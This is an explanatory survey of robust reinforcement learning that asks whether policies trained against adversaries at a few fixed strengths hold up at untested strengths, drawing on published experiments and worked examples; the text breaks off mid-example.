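# Do robust reinforcement learning policies trained at a few adversary strengths work at strengths they never saw?

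## What does it mean to train a policy at a given adversary strength?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, define it as a mapping from each state to a probability distribution over actions, and most current systems store that mapping in a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

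R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected return as high as possible.

Agents mostly learn in simulators, which never match the world exactly. The real robot may be a little heavier, the floor more slippery, or the sensors noisier. A policy that earns a high return in training can fail badly under such differences. Robust reinforcement learning tries to prevent this, and one of its main tools is an adversary, a second program that disturbs the agent during training so that the agent learns to cope. Before training begins, the designer chooses how much the adversary may disturb the agent, usually by setting a single number called the adversary strength. After deployment, nobody controls the strength of the disturbance, which may be weaker or stronger than in training, or fall between two strengths that the designer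 tried.

### The game between agent and adversary

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) uses an idea from control theory, which treats errors in the simulator as extra forces on the system. For instance, higher friction than expected acts like a force at the contact points that opposes the motion. The paper therefore has an adversary push the simulated robot, rather than listing every way reality might differ from the simulator. At every step, both players observe the same state and choose an action. The agent receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r, so the game is zero-sum.

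Write J(π, ν) for the expected return when the agent follows policy π and the adversary follows policy ν, and N(k) for the set of adversaries that strength k permits. Training at strength k then means looking for the policy that solves

max over π of [ min over ν in N(k) of J(π, ν) ].

The inner minimum is the return a policy earns against the most damaging adversary allowed at strength k. The outer maximum selects the policy for which this return is highest. At k = 0 the adversary can do nothing, so the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. A policy's return with no adversary is its nominal return.

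Nobody solves this exactly for neural networks. Pinto and colleagues alternate between improving the agent for some iterations against a frozen adversary and improving the adversary against the frozen agent. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applies the same alternation to adversaries that corrupt what the agent observes. It uses the fact that when the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with the agent as part of the environment and the reward's sign flipped. An adversary trained this way against a particular policy is a learned attack. On two simulated running robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, the learned attack made the agent run backwards, whereas the strongest earlier attack only stopped it.

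A policy can be trained at a given strength without an adversary. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds a penalty to PPO, a standard training algorithm. The penalty grows with the largest change in the policy's behaviour that any permitted corruption of the observation could cause. The strength rises linearly from zero to its target over the first three-quarters of training and stays there for the rest, so a policy labelled with the target strength has also been trained at every smaller strength.

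### What the number measures

In the game of Pinto and colleagues, strength is the maximum force F that the adversary can apply, so the force f at each step must satisfy ‖f‖ ≤ F. The adversary pushes on the foot in Hopper, a one-legged robot; on the torso and both feet in HalfCheetah; and on the centre of the pole in InvertedPendulum, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. A value of F means little unless we also know which body the force acts on.

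Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere with the agent's actions instead. Their α, the action share, runs from 0 to 1 and comes in two forms. In the takeover form, the adversary replaces the agent's action with probability α, so the combined policy is

(1 − α) π(a | s) + α ν(a | s).

In the blended form, the environment always receives a weighted average of the agent's action a and the adversary's action ā:

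(1 − α) a + α ā.

If α = 0.2 and the agent commands +1 on a motor while the adversary commands −1, then under takeover the motor receives +1 on about four steps in five and −1 on the rest. Under blending it receives 0.6 on every step. The average command is 0.6 in both cases, but Tessler and colleagues liken takeover to a sudden push and blending to a constant opposing force, such as extra weight. The takeover game always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas the blended game can require the agent to randomise.

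The observation budget ε concerns what the agent perceives. In the 2020 work of Zhang and colleagues, the adversary replaces the true state s with a false one, ŝ, subject to

‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε,

which means that no single coordinate of the observation may move by more than ε. The agent acts on ŝ while the environment carries on from s. For the simulated robots, the limit applies to normalised observations, so that ε counts in something like standard deviations of each sensor reading.

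| Measure | What the adversary may do | What a value of 0.2 means |
|---|---|---|
| Action share α, takeover | Replace the agent's action on some steps | The adversary acts on a fifth of the steps, on average |
| Action share α, blended | Mix its action into the agent's on every step | The adversary's action has a fifth of the weight |
| Observation budget ε | Falsify what the agent observes | Each normalised reading may be off by up to 0.2 |
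| Force bound F | Push chosen parts of the body | A push of at most 0.2 units of force |

The settings α = 0.2 and ε = 0.2 are not comparable. Setting α to 0.2 takes away a fifth of the agent's control over its actions, whereas setting ε to 0.2 leaves the agent in full control but makes its observations slightly wrong. The value of α also cannot exceed 1, while ε has no natural upper limit. No general formula converts one into the other, because the harm from a false observation depends on how sharply the policy reacts to it. A theorem in the 2020 paper bounds the loss from the worst observation attack by a constant times the largest change that a permitted perturbation can cause in the policy's action distribution, so two policies under the same ε can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are.

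Even when the measure of strength is the same, its values do not carry over between tasks. The same paper sets ε at 0.05 for Walker2d (a two-legged walker), 0.075 for Hopper, 0.2 for Ant, 0.3 for InvertedPendulum and 1.5 for Reacher (a simulated arm). Notation also differs between papers. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) adopts the blended game but writes the executed action as a + αā, without shrinking the agent's part. In the motor example, that gives 0.8 where the original rule gives 0.6. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses ε for a limit on the change to the action, not the observation.

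Training against one kind of disturbance can still protect a policy against another. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested disturbances to observations, actions and physical dynamics separately in *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark of 17 robust methods. They found that the disturbance a method targets does not reliably predict where it does best. One method built for false observations also led the online methods on action disturbances. However, we cannot use a strength on one scale to work out how much protection to expect on another.

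The strength ε also limits what an attacker can do but doesn't specify which attack they use. At ε = 0.075 on Hopper, the ordinary PPO agent in the 2020 experiments earned a return of 3,168 with no attack, 2,915 under random noise and 734 under the most damaging of five attacks, all within the same budget. A return reported at ε = 0.075 therefore means little unless the reader also knows which attack produced it.

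### Up to the limit, or exactly at the limit

Most of these definitions set a maximum strength, so an observation adversary with budget ε may use any amount up to ε. Other work fixes the size of the disturbance and lets the adversary choose only its direction. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates an attack into direction and magnitude, and its comparisons include agents trained at one constant magnitude. Suppose a sensor reads 0.40 and the limit is 0.10. An adversary that may go up to the limit can show the agent any value from 0.30 to 0.50. One that must use the full limit can show only 0.30 or 0.50, so the agent never trains on the values in between.

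The adversary's share of the action, α, is fixed throughout training, but it is also in effect a ceiling on how much the adversary changes the action. Against a deterministic policy, the adversary can choose the same action as the agent, which leaves the action unchanged.

When strength is a ceiling, a stronger adversary can do everything a weaker one can, so N(k) grows with k. A minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, so a policy whose true worst-case return is 800 at ε = 0.10 earns at least 800 against any adversary at ε = 0.05. This floor is useful, but another policy might earn 2,000 at the lower strength. Training at a constant magnitude provides no such floor, because a policy that performs well when every reading is off by 0.10 may still perform badly when readings are off by 0.05. The floor also depends on the return against the worst possible adversary, while experiments measure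 the return against the worst one found.

### Why designers train at one strength, or a few

The most obvious reason to use only a few strengths is computing time, since each additional strength requires another training run. For agents that play Atari games, Zhang and colleagues in 2020 needed roughly 15 hours on one graphics card for ordinary training and 40 to 50 hours for the robust versions. Testing can take even more computing time, because a learned attack has to train against the particular policy it targets, and a second test strength would need a second set of attackers. The evaluation in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses separately trained attackers for every policy and runs each attack for 1,000 episodes. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports that testing six methods against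 learned attacks takes about 8,292 CPU-hours per environment, or nearly 1,400 per method, not counting the search for good training settings.

Strong adversaries can also make training unstable, which discourages designers from trying high values of α. For this reason, Deshpande, Minai and Kumar (2021), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control*, trained their drone controller only at α = 0.1. Tessler and colleagues tried five values between 0.01 and 0.2 on Hopper, chose 0.1 as a conservative value, and used it on the other tasks without further tuning.

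Researchers otherwise choose the adversary's strength by convention. Observation budgets of 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for HalfCheetah go back to the papers of 2020 and 2021. Both of the 2026 papers on learned attacks keep the customary budget for each task, one of them expressly so that its results remain comparable with earlier ones. Comparability is a sensible reason to keep a benchmark's budgets fixed, but it has no bearing on how large an actual robot's sensor errors will be.

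### Training grids and robustness profiles

An invented example fixes the remaining vocabulary. A designer trains two policies for a walking robot, policy A at α = 0.1 and policy B at α = 0.3. The list {0.1, 0.3} is the training grid. An untrained strength between two values of the grid, such as 0.2, is an intermediate strength. A strength below the lowest value or above the highest, such as 0 or 0.4, is an out-of-range strength. The designer then tests both policies at five strengths, each time against the most damaging adversary available, and records the average return:

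| Test strength α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A (trained at 0.1) | 950 | 900 | 700 | 400 | 150 |
| Policy B (trained at 0.3) | 700 | 690 | 660 | 600 | 500 |

Each row, drawn as a curve, is a robustness profile, which shows one policy's return at each test strength. The leftmost entry is the nominal return. If α is an upper limit and the attacks are the worst possible, a profile can only stay level or fall from left to right. A measured profile that rises indicates a weak attack or measurement noise.

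Zhang and colleagues plotted a profile of this kind in 2020 for ordinary and robust PPO agents, with five attacks at each of several values of ε and 50 episodes per point. Deshpande and colleagues trained a drone policy against an adversary at α = 0.1, then tested it with random noise that disturbed the motor commands with probabilities from 0 to 0.5, while also varying the drone's mass from half to double. Their test is informative about robustness in general, but a noise probability of 0.1 does not match the training strength, because random noise on a tenth of the steps is much milder than an adversary taking control on a tenth of the steps.

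*RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark that includes simulated highway driving, tests agents at five observation budgets from 0 to 0.05 and reduces each profile to one score, the area under the curve divided by the unattacked baseline. A score of 1 means no loss. The single score is convenient, but it hides how policies compare at each strength, which is what matters for choosing between them. In the invented example, the areas under the two curves are identical (255 each, with straight lines between points). Dividing by each policy's own nominal return gives A a score of 0.67 and B a score of 0.91, which makes B look far better, even though A earns more than B at every strength up to about 0.22 and less only beyond that.

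## Does a policy trained at one strength hold up at others?

A policy's return usually falls as the test strength rises, but a stronger adversary makes the task harder for every policy, so the fall alone doesn't show that training failed to carry over. To judge transfer, we need to compare the policy with two others at the same test strength. Comparing it with a policy trained at that strength measures how much return is lost to the mismatch, and comparing it with a policy trained with no adversary measures how much protection is left. In the invented walking-robot example, policy A (trained at α = 0.1) earns 400 at α = 0.3, where policy B earns 600, so the mismatch lowers the return by 200. Most of the experiments below allow only one of these comparisons, and several allow neither in full.

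### A simulated runner trained at fixed magnitudes

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, contains the most direct test. The researchers started with one HalfCheetah agent trained for 20 million steps without attacks, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. They then fine-tuned copies of it for 30 million more steps while an adversary falsified the observations. Some copies faced attacks of constant magnitude, some faced magnitudes drawn uniformly between zero and a maximum, and the rest faced an adaptive adversary, which attacks hard where the agent can still recover and gently where it can't. The researchers tested the agents at attack magnitudes of ε = 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, with three training seeds per setting.

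The attack uses the agent's critic, the network that estimates future return, to find the direction in which a small change to the observation would lead to the action the critic rates worst. It then shifts the observation by exactly ε in that direction. Here ε is the Euclidean length of the whole shift, whereas the usual HalfCheetah budget of 0.15 limits the change to each number in the observation separately. HalfCheetah observations contain 17 numbers, so a shift of length 0.15 spread evenly over them changes each one by only about 0.036.

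Agents trained at a constant attack magnitude were robust at that magnitude, but their robustness transferred poorly to significantly smaller or larger attacks. Agents trained on uniformly sampled magnitudes coped with a wider range. The best adaptive agents did even better under attack and also had a higher nominal return. The paper plots the returns as curves, so the direction of these differences is clearer than their exact size.

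An appendix repeats the comparison with two milder attacks and finds the same tendencies. One attack shifts the observation in a random direction. The other looks for directions that change the agent's action, whether or not the change does harm. In the main result, the adaptive agent is ahead at every non-zero magnitude. The appendix reports that at some magnitudes, agents tailored to those conditions slightly beat the adaptive agent, but lost to it when there was no attack or a stronger one. If a specialist is the best available policy at its own strength, a designer could gain by keeping several specialists and choosing well between them.

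This is good evidence that specialisation can happen, but it comes from one robot and three seeds. The specialised agents also trained at exactly one magnitude, so we can't assume that the loss at small strengths would be as sharp if the adversary could use any amount up to a limit during training. The experiment also doesn't show that the adaptive agents cope with unfamiliar strengths, because they trained on magnitudes of up to 0.5 and the tests between 0 and 0.2 fell within that range.

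### Stronger than in training

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) reports a more favourable result for a different kind of attack. It studies agents that learn a new task from the record of their own actions and rewards, without changing the network's weights. An attacker can mislead such an agent after deployment by falsifying the rewards it sees.

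The main test is a bandit problem. The agent chooses 500 times between five options without knowing their average rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. On 40% of the steps, the attacker adds a fixed amount to the reward the agent sees, with a separate amount for each option. The poisoning budget limits the combined size of the five amounts, measured as a Euclidean length, and the attacker is penalized for exceeding it. A budget of 3 is large in this setting because, if the attacker uses it all on one option, that option's apparent reward shifts by 1.2 on average, more than the whole range of the true averages.

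The researchers trained one agent against attackers with a budget of 1 and tested it at budgets of 1, 3 and 5. The table below shows the true reward each agent lost over the 500 choices, compared with always choosing the best option, so lower is better. It also covers the agent trained at budget 3, the same transformer without adversarial training, and Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm that picks each option with the probability that it is the best. In the rows for trained attackers, each agent faces attackers trained against the same type of agent. For the adversarially trained agents, these attackers came from a run with a different random seed.

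| Test | Trained at budget 1 | Trained at budget 3 | No adversarial training | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 14.7 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 8.7 |
| Trained attacker, budget 1 | 29.3 | – | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Trained attacker, budget 3 | 28.5 | 24.2 | 58.2 | 94.1 |
| Trained attacker, budget 5 | 34.9 | – | 56.1 | 65.3 |
| Random shifts, budget 1 | 31.7 | – | 28.2 | 26.7 |
| Random shifts, budget 3 | 38.5 | 38.7 | 34.1 | 31.6 |
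| Random shifts, budget 5 | 69.8 | – | 58.3 | 54.9 |

At a test budget of 3, the agent trained at budget 1 lost 28.5 (95% interval ±1.6), the agent trained at budget 3 lost 24.2 (±1.2), and the transformer with no adversarial training lost 58.2. Training at a third of the test strength therefore kept about 87% of the benefit of training at the test strength itself. The mismatch did make the loss slightly larger, since the two agents' intervals don't overlap.

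The result at budget 5 is harder to interpret. The loss of 34.9 is well below 56.1, but Thompson sampling lost less at budget 5 than at budget 3. That should be impossible against the best attackers, because the larger budget allows every attack the smaller one does. The attackers in the table had trained for only 20 rounds. When Sasnauskas and colleagues ran the budget-5 training for longer, the larger budget did do more harm to Thompson sampling and to the undefended transformer. The agent would therefore probably lose more than 34.9 to attackers trained for longer.

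The results with random shifts support this suspicion. At budget 5, the agent trained at budget 1 lost an average of 69.8 to them, twice what it lost to trained attackers with the same budget. This was the worst average loss among the six algorithms tested, five of which had no adversarial training, although the interval is wide (±12.6) and overlaps with most of the others. Even the agent trained and tested at budget 3 lost more to random shifts than to trained attackers. So the study shows good transfer against one family of attackers, but we shouldn't take its figures as worst cases.

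Changing the type of attacker after training also did more damage than increasing its budget. In a separate experiment at budget 3, an agent trained against fixed shifts lost 22.8 when it faced fixed shifts, but 88.1 against an adaptive attacker, which chooses each false reward based on what has happened so far. An agent trained against adaptive attackers lost 37.1 against the adaptive attacker.

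In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) tested controllers against forces stronger than training allowed. The controllers balance either one pole on a cart or two poles linked end to end, while an adversary pushes sideways on the pole (the upper one in the two-pole task). During training, the adversary could push with at most 2.5 units of force in the one-pole task and 5 in the two-pole task. The tests replaced the adversary with a constant push of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 6 units, so the forces outside the training range were 4 and 6 in the one-pole task and only 6 in the two-pole task.

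Their own method, CoDRA, rewards the adversary for the cost it causes relative to the squared size of its pushes. The adversary then gains from pushing harder only if the cost grows faster than the squared force. Lee and Lee compared it with RARL (the method of Pinto and colleagues), two action-share methods at α = 0.1, training with varied masses, training with random pushes, and ordinary training. Each method had 20 training seeds. In the two-pole task the results were as follows, again with lower numbers better:

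| Constant push | CoDRA: cost | CoDRA: episodes ending in a fall | Best other method: cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0% | 0.91 (random pushes) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0% | 2.54 (random pushes) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 8% | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 (out of range) | 7.29 | 78% | 8.01 (RARL) |

CoDRA fell in 8% of episodes just inside the training limit and in 78% just outside it, but the table suggests a more gradual decline. The best other method's cost was about eleven times CoDRA's with no push, four times at a force of 2, twice at 4 and 1.1 times at 6. CoDRA had lost most of its relative advantage before the force left the training range. Part of the narrowing may also come from how the task counts cost. A fall ends the episode with a single penalty of 10, so the cost has little room to grow once most episodes end in a fall.

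In the one-pole task, adversarial training gave no detectable protection against forces above the training maximum. At a force of 6, more than twice that maximum, the average cost was 28.5 for RARL, 28.8 for ordinary training and 34.1 for CoDRA. CoDRA's results varied so much between seeds (a standard deviation of 22.8) that these differences could easily be chance. Training with random pushes did no better, at 41.0. Those pushes came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, so they exceeded 6 units on roughly one step in twenty, but a brief push of 6 units is a much milder disturbance than one that lasts a whole episode.

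Lee and Lee trained each method at only one force limit per task. Without a controller trained at a limit of 6, we can't tell how much of the failure at 6 comes from unfamiliarity and how much from the difficulty of withstanding such a push. They also point out that the constant push isn't a worst case. An adversary that timed its pushes could presumably do more harm with the same force.

Earlier work on video games shows how suddenly protection can run out. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, compared several defences on Atari games at four observation budgets. A budget of 1/255 lets the attacker change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255. The attack takes ten small steps along the network's gradient to find a change that alters the agent's decision. Average scores on two games were:

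| Game and method | ε = 0 | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner, no defence | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| RoadRunner, WocaR-DQN | 44,156 | 44,079 | 38,720 | 3,490 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |
| RoadRunner, SortRL | 43,697 | 44,596 | 39,766 | 40,905 |
| Pong, SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.75 |
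| Pong, RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |

SA-DQN is the Atari version of the penalty method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, it won every point at a budget of 3/255 and lost nearly every point at 5/255. WocaR-DQN, which trains on an estimate of the worst-case return, kept 88% of its RoadRunner score at 3/255 but only 8% at 5/255. The table gives the test budgets but not the training budgets, so it doesn't measure transfer from one known strength to another. It does show that a steady score at low strengths is no evidence of a steady score at higher ones, since testing SA-DQN on Pong only up to 3/255 would have missed its losses at 5/255.

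SortRL, proposed by Nie, Ji and colleagues, has a more predictable limit. Its network gives each action a score and, by design, changing every pixel by at most ε changes each score by at most ε. An attacker can therefore lower the best action's score by at most ε and raise the second-best's by at most ε, which cannot change the decision if the best action leads by more than 2ε. A lead of 0.04, for instance, protects the decision at every ε below 0.02, which includes 5/255. At larger ε the guarantee no longer holds, although the agent may still do well. On the game Freeway, SortRL scored about 33.9 at every ε up to 5/255. At 20/255 it still scored 27.2, against 21.2 for the best earlier method, which used a curriculum of adversarial training.

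Researchers can also expose a policy to an attack strength without training on it, for instance by using that strength to choose which version of the policy to keep. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) trains policies to steer four robots to their goals on a small grid, and treats training strength and test strength as separate quantities. Ordinary training gave a success rate of 95.8% with no attack and 2.5% in the worst of 21 attack settings. Adversarial training raised the worst case to 59.2%, and adding a term that rewards stable decisions raised it to 77.5%. Ahmed chose which saved version of the adversarially trained policy to keep by testing candidates under attack at ε = 0.10 and 0.20. A later test at 0.20 is therefore not a test at a wholly unseen strength, whatever the training strength was.

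### Weaker than in training

Most evidence about strengths below the training value concerns zero strength, where there is no adversary. Designers care about this case because a robot may spend most of its working life with little or no disturbance, and a policy trained against a strong adversary may earn less return under those conditions.

Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) report early and rather discouraging results in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*. They trained RARL controllers to balance a pole on a cart with the adversary's force scaled to 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0, then tested all four under the same conditions. The table shows the average error relative to the target position, so lower is better. The PPO controller had no adversary during training.

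| Test | PPO | RARL 0.01 | RARL 0.1 | RARL 0.5 | RARL 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| Random taps, up to 1 unit | 20.1 | 16.5 | 21.7 | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| Random taps, up to 3 units | 25.5 | 27.4 | 26.9 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Pole and cart parameters × 1.5 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 18.0 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The two stronger settings more than halved the error under the heavier taps, but they multiplied the error on an undisturbed cart by 14 and 32. Designers fear this trade-off. The table also gives little evidence that results change smoothly with training strength. A scale of 0.1 did worse than 0.5 in every row, including the undisturbed one, where weaker training should have an advantage. A scale of 1.0 never beat 0.5, even under the heavier taps. The study gives no margins of uncertainty for these errors, so some of the unevenness may come from chance differences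 between training runs.

The same paper tests RAP, the adversarial-populations method of Vinitsky and colleagues, at the same four scales. The scale hardly affected the error with no disturbance, which stayed between 0.21 and 0.24, or the error under the heavier taps, which stayed between 25 and 28, close to PPO's. RAP's adversary disturbs actions and doesn't tap the pole, so its training had little bearing on the tap test. The training should have helped under strong action noise, but the errors there were 0.8, 0.3, 1.6 and 0.3 at the four scales, compared with 0.3 for PPO, which trained without an adversary.

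More recent results show that preparing for a strong adversary need not ruin performance without one. In Lee and Lee's two-pole task, CoDRA had about one-thirtieth the cost of ordinary training when nothing pushed the pole. But the outcome depends heavily on the task and the method. In their one-pole task, the two action-share methods had undisturbed costs of 4.2 and 8.2, against 0.6 for ordinary training. The reward-poisoning agents did modestly worse than the undefended transformer with no attack, losing 14.7 and 13.0 against its 11.5. The agent trained at the larger budget did no worse than the one trained at the smaller budget, so a stronger adversary in training doesn't always mean worse performance without an attack.

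Strengths that are weaker than in training but above zero have received less attention. The main evidence of a problem comes from the HalfCheetah experiment, where specialists coped poorly with attacks much smaller than those they trained on. In the force sweep, CoDRA's cost rose steadily from 0.08 with no push to 0.62 at a force of 2, with no sign of difficulty at forces well below the limit of 5. The two findings are compatible, because CoDRA's adversary could push with any force up to its limit, while the HalfCheetah specialists trained at one exact magnitude. The HalfCheetah experiment also gives this explanation some indirect support. Copies of the same agent that trained on random magnitudes from zero up to a maximum were robust over a wider range than the specialists, although CoDRA's adversary chose its force rather than having it set at random. The reward-poisoning study did not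 test the agent trained at budget 3 at budget 1.

### Between two trained strengths

Intermediate strengths are the least tested. Testing one requires policies trained at strengths above and below it, and measuring what is lost requires another policy trained at the test strength itself. In the invented example, policies A and B earn 700 and 660 at α = 0.2. Whether that is good depends on what a policy trained at 0.2 would earn. If it would earn 720, the training grid {0.1, 0.3} is fine enough, but if it would earn 900, the designer should have trained a third policy.

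In 2022, Glossop and colleagues trained PPO and RAP agents at several noise levels and tested every agent across a range of levels, with separate grids for noise in the dynamics, the actions and the observations. The design suits this question, though the noise was random rather than chosen by an adversary. Agents trained with little or no noise did best in almost all tests, even under heavy noise, whereas specialised agents would have done best near their own training level. Heavy training noise helped only under heavy test noise in the dynamics, and then only slightly. Training with any noise in the observations reduced the return to nearly zero.

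The agents trained with noise still did worse when the researchers extended PPO's training with noisy dynamics from 1 million to 2 million steps. We can therefore learn little from the grid about intermediate strengths, because many of the agents in it had not learned to balance the pole well at any strength. The 2026 HalfCheetah experiment avoided this problem by fine-tuning an agent that could already run, and the specialisation did appear.

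That experiment is also the closest anyone has come to testing intermediate strengths against an adversary, since it compares agents trained at several constant magnitudes on the same range of tests. But it found poor transfer to *significantly* smaller or larger attacks, which leaves open how an agent does at a magnitude only slightly different from its own. A designer needs to know this to decide how far apart to space the training strengths. Two or three policies may cover the whole range if robustness fades slowly around each trained value, but no practical number will if it fades quickly.

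In their reward-poisoning study, Sasnauskas and colleagues trained agents at budgets of 1, 3 and 5, but tested only the budget-1 agent at other budgets. Testing the budget-1 and budget-5 agents at budget 3, alongside the agent trained there, would have properly measured how well policies hold up at an intermediate strength, without training any more agents.

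## Why does performance change between trained strengths?

Part of the explanation follows from how researchers define the adversary. When strength is the most the adversary is allowed to do, any policy's worst-case return at its trained strength is also a lower bound on its worst-case return at every lower strength. How useful this bound is depends on the kind of adversary and on how much the best achievable return changes between the two strengths.

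### The floor at lower strengths

W(π, k) is the return of policy π against the worst adversary that strength k permits. The floor means that W(π, j) ≥ W(π, k) whenever j < k. It holds in the takeover game because a strong adversary can imitate a weak one, and so can do at least as much damage. At α = 0.5, for example, the adversary can copy the agent's action on 80% of its turns, so it interferes on only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the steps, as an adversary at α = 0.1 would.

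In the blended game, the adversary can imitate a weaker one by moving its action towards the agent's, but only if it can predict what the agent will do. The floor can therefore fail for a policy that randomises. Suppose the reward is 1 − |a| for an executed action a, and the policy commands +1 or −1 at random. The policy earns 0 per step with no adversary, but at α = 0.5 it earns 0.5 on average whatever the adversary does, because blending halves the agent's own bad commands.

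Where the floor holds, it also limits how far a policy can fall short of the best achievable return. Let V(k) be the highest worst-case return that any policy can achieve at strength k. A policy that achieves V(0.3) at α = 0.3 gets at least that return at α = 0.1, so it falls short of the best possible return there, V(0.1), by at most V(0.1) − V(0.3). This limit is small if the best achievable return hardly changes between the two strengths, but otherwise the shortfall can be large.

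*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with a small gridworld, where the agent can earn a reward at a goal but some cells on the way end the episode with a penalty. An ordinary planning algorithm finds the way to the goal, but a robust one, which plans for a large set of possible disturbances, avoids the path. This caution makes sense if the worst disturbances occur, but otherwise it needlessly gives up the reward. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, argue that real attacks will often be weaker than the worst case, because an attacker may first have to get past well-protected sensors and because the most damaging attack is hard to learn.

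Above the trained strength, the inequality gives only an upper limit. A policy that earns 800 in the worst case at ε = 0.10 earns at most 800 in the worst case at ε = 0.15, and it may earn nothing.

### When attacks must use the full limit

No such floor exists when every attack has to use the full limit, and a weaker attack can do far more damage than the one the policy trained on. Suppose a car's sensor reads 0.57 when there is an obstacle ahead and 0.43 when the road is clear. The two cases are equally common, and the agent earns 1 point per step for braking at an obstacle or driving on when the road is clear. During training, an adversary shifts every reading up or down by exactly 0.08. The agent sees 0.49 or 0.65 when there is an obstacle and 0.35 or 0.51 when there isn't, so it can learn the right action for each of the four readings and never make a mistake.

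If the attack is weakened to exactly 0.06, the adversary can turn an obstacle's 0.57 into 0.51, which the agent has learned to treat as a clear road, and a clear road's 0.43 into 0.49, which the agent has learned to treat as an obstacle. The agent then gets every step wrong, although the simple rule of braking above 0.5 would get every step right.

Something similar may have happened to the specialised HalfCheetah agents, whose robustness transferred poorly to much weaker attacks. All three attack formulas in that study scale the shift to exactly the chosen length, so the floor argument doesn't cover them. But the agents could also have transferred poorly even if the floor had applied, because it only rules out a return below the trained worst case. An agent can stay above that level and still do much worse than other agents, as the cautious gridworld planner does. Researchers could test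 which explanation is right by training agents against an adversary that chooses the most damaging length up to the same maximum, and checking whether the poor transfer remains.

Research on image classifiers makes the first explanation more plausible, although a classifier makes single decisions rather than a sequence of them. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) trained a classifier against an attack that takes one step along the network's gradient and moves each pixel by the full 8/255. For the first dozen passes through the data, longer shifts in that direction did more damage than shorter ones, as expected. Then the classifier abruptly lost its robustness to a stronger attack that takes ten smaller steps. After that, the most damaging shift in the same direction was only about 20% of the full length. They suggest that the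 network had formed a new decision boundary around the full-length examples, much as the agent in the car example learned four exact readings.

They also tried a one-step attack whose length adapts to each image. The classifier again lost its robustness, but longer shifts remained more damaging than shorter ones. So a fixed length doesn't seem necessary for the collapse, but it may explain why small shifts became more dangerous than large ones. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) proposes a similar mechanism, in which training with large steps reduces errors near the edge of the budget while errors inside it grow. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) avoids the collapse with a one-step method that flattens the loss around each image.

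*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives a different account of the collapse. In one run, accuracy against a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass through the data, while the classifier still resisted the attack it was training on. Pan then moved the network's weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to their values after the collapse. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robustness fell by 69–77%. On this account, the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training doesn't bring them back. An agent could likewise look safe against its training attack after losing its protection against others, but neither study tested this in reinforcement learning.

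### A policy that is best only in between

Even perfect training against worst-case adversaries can leave a performance gap at intermediate strengths, because the best policy there may differ from every trained policy. Suppose an agent can reach its goal by three routes. The short route crosses a narrow bridge, where the adversary strikes with probability α. The agent gets a reward of 10 if it crosses safely and 0 if the adversary strikes, so the expected return is 10(1 − α). The middle route also has one exposed step, but a strike there only reduces the reward from 8.5 to 4.5, so the expected return is 8.5 − 4α. The long route has no exposed step and always gives a reward of 7.

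| Strength α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 9 | 7.5 | 7 | 6.25 | 5 |
| Middle route | 8.5 | 8.1 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7 | 6.5 |
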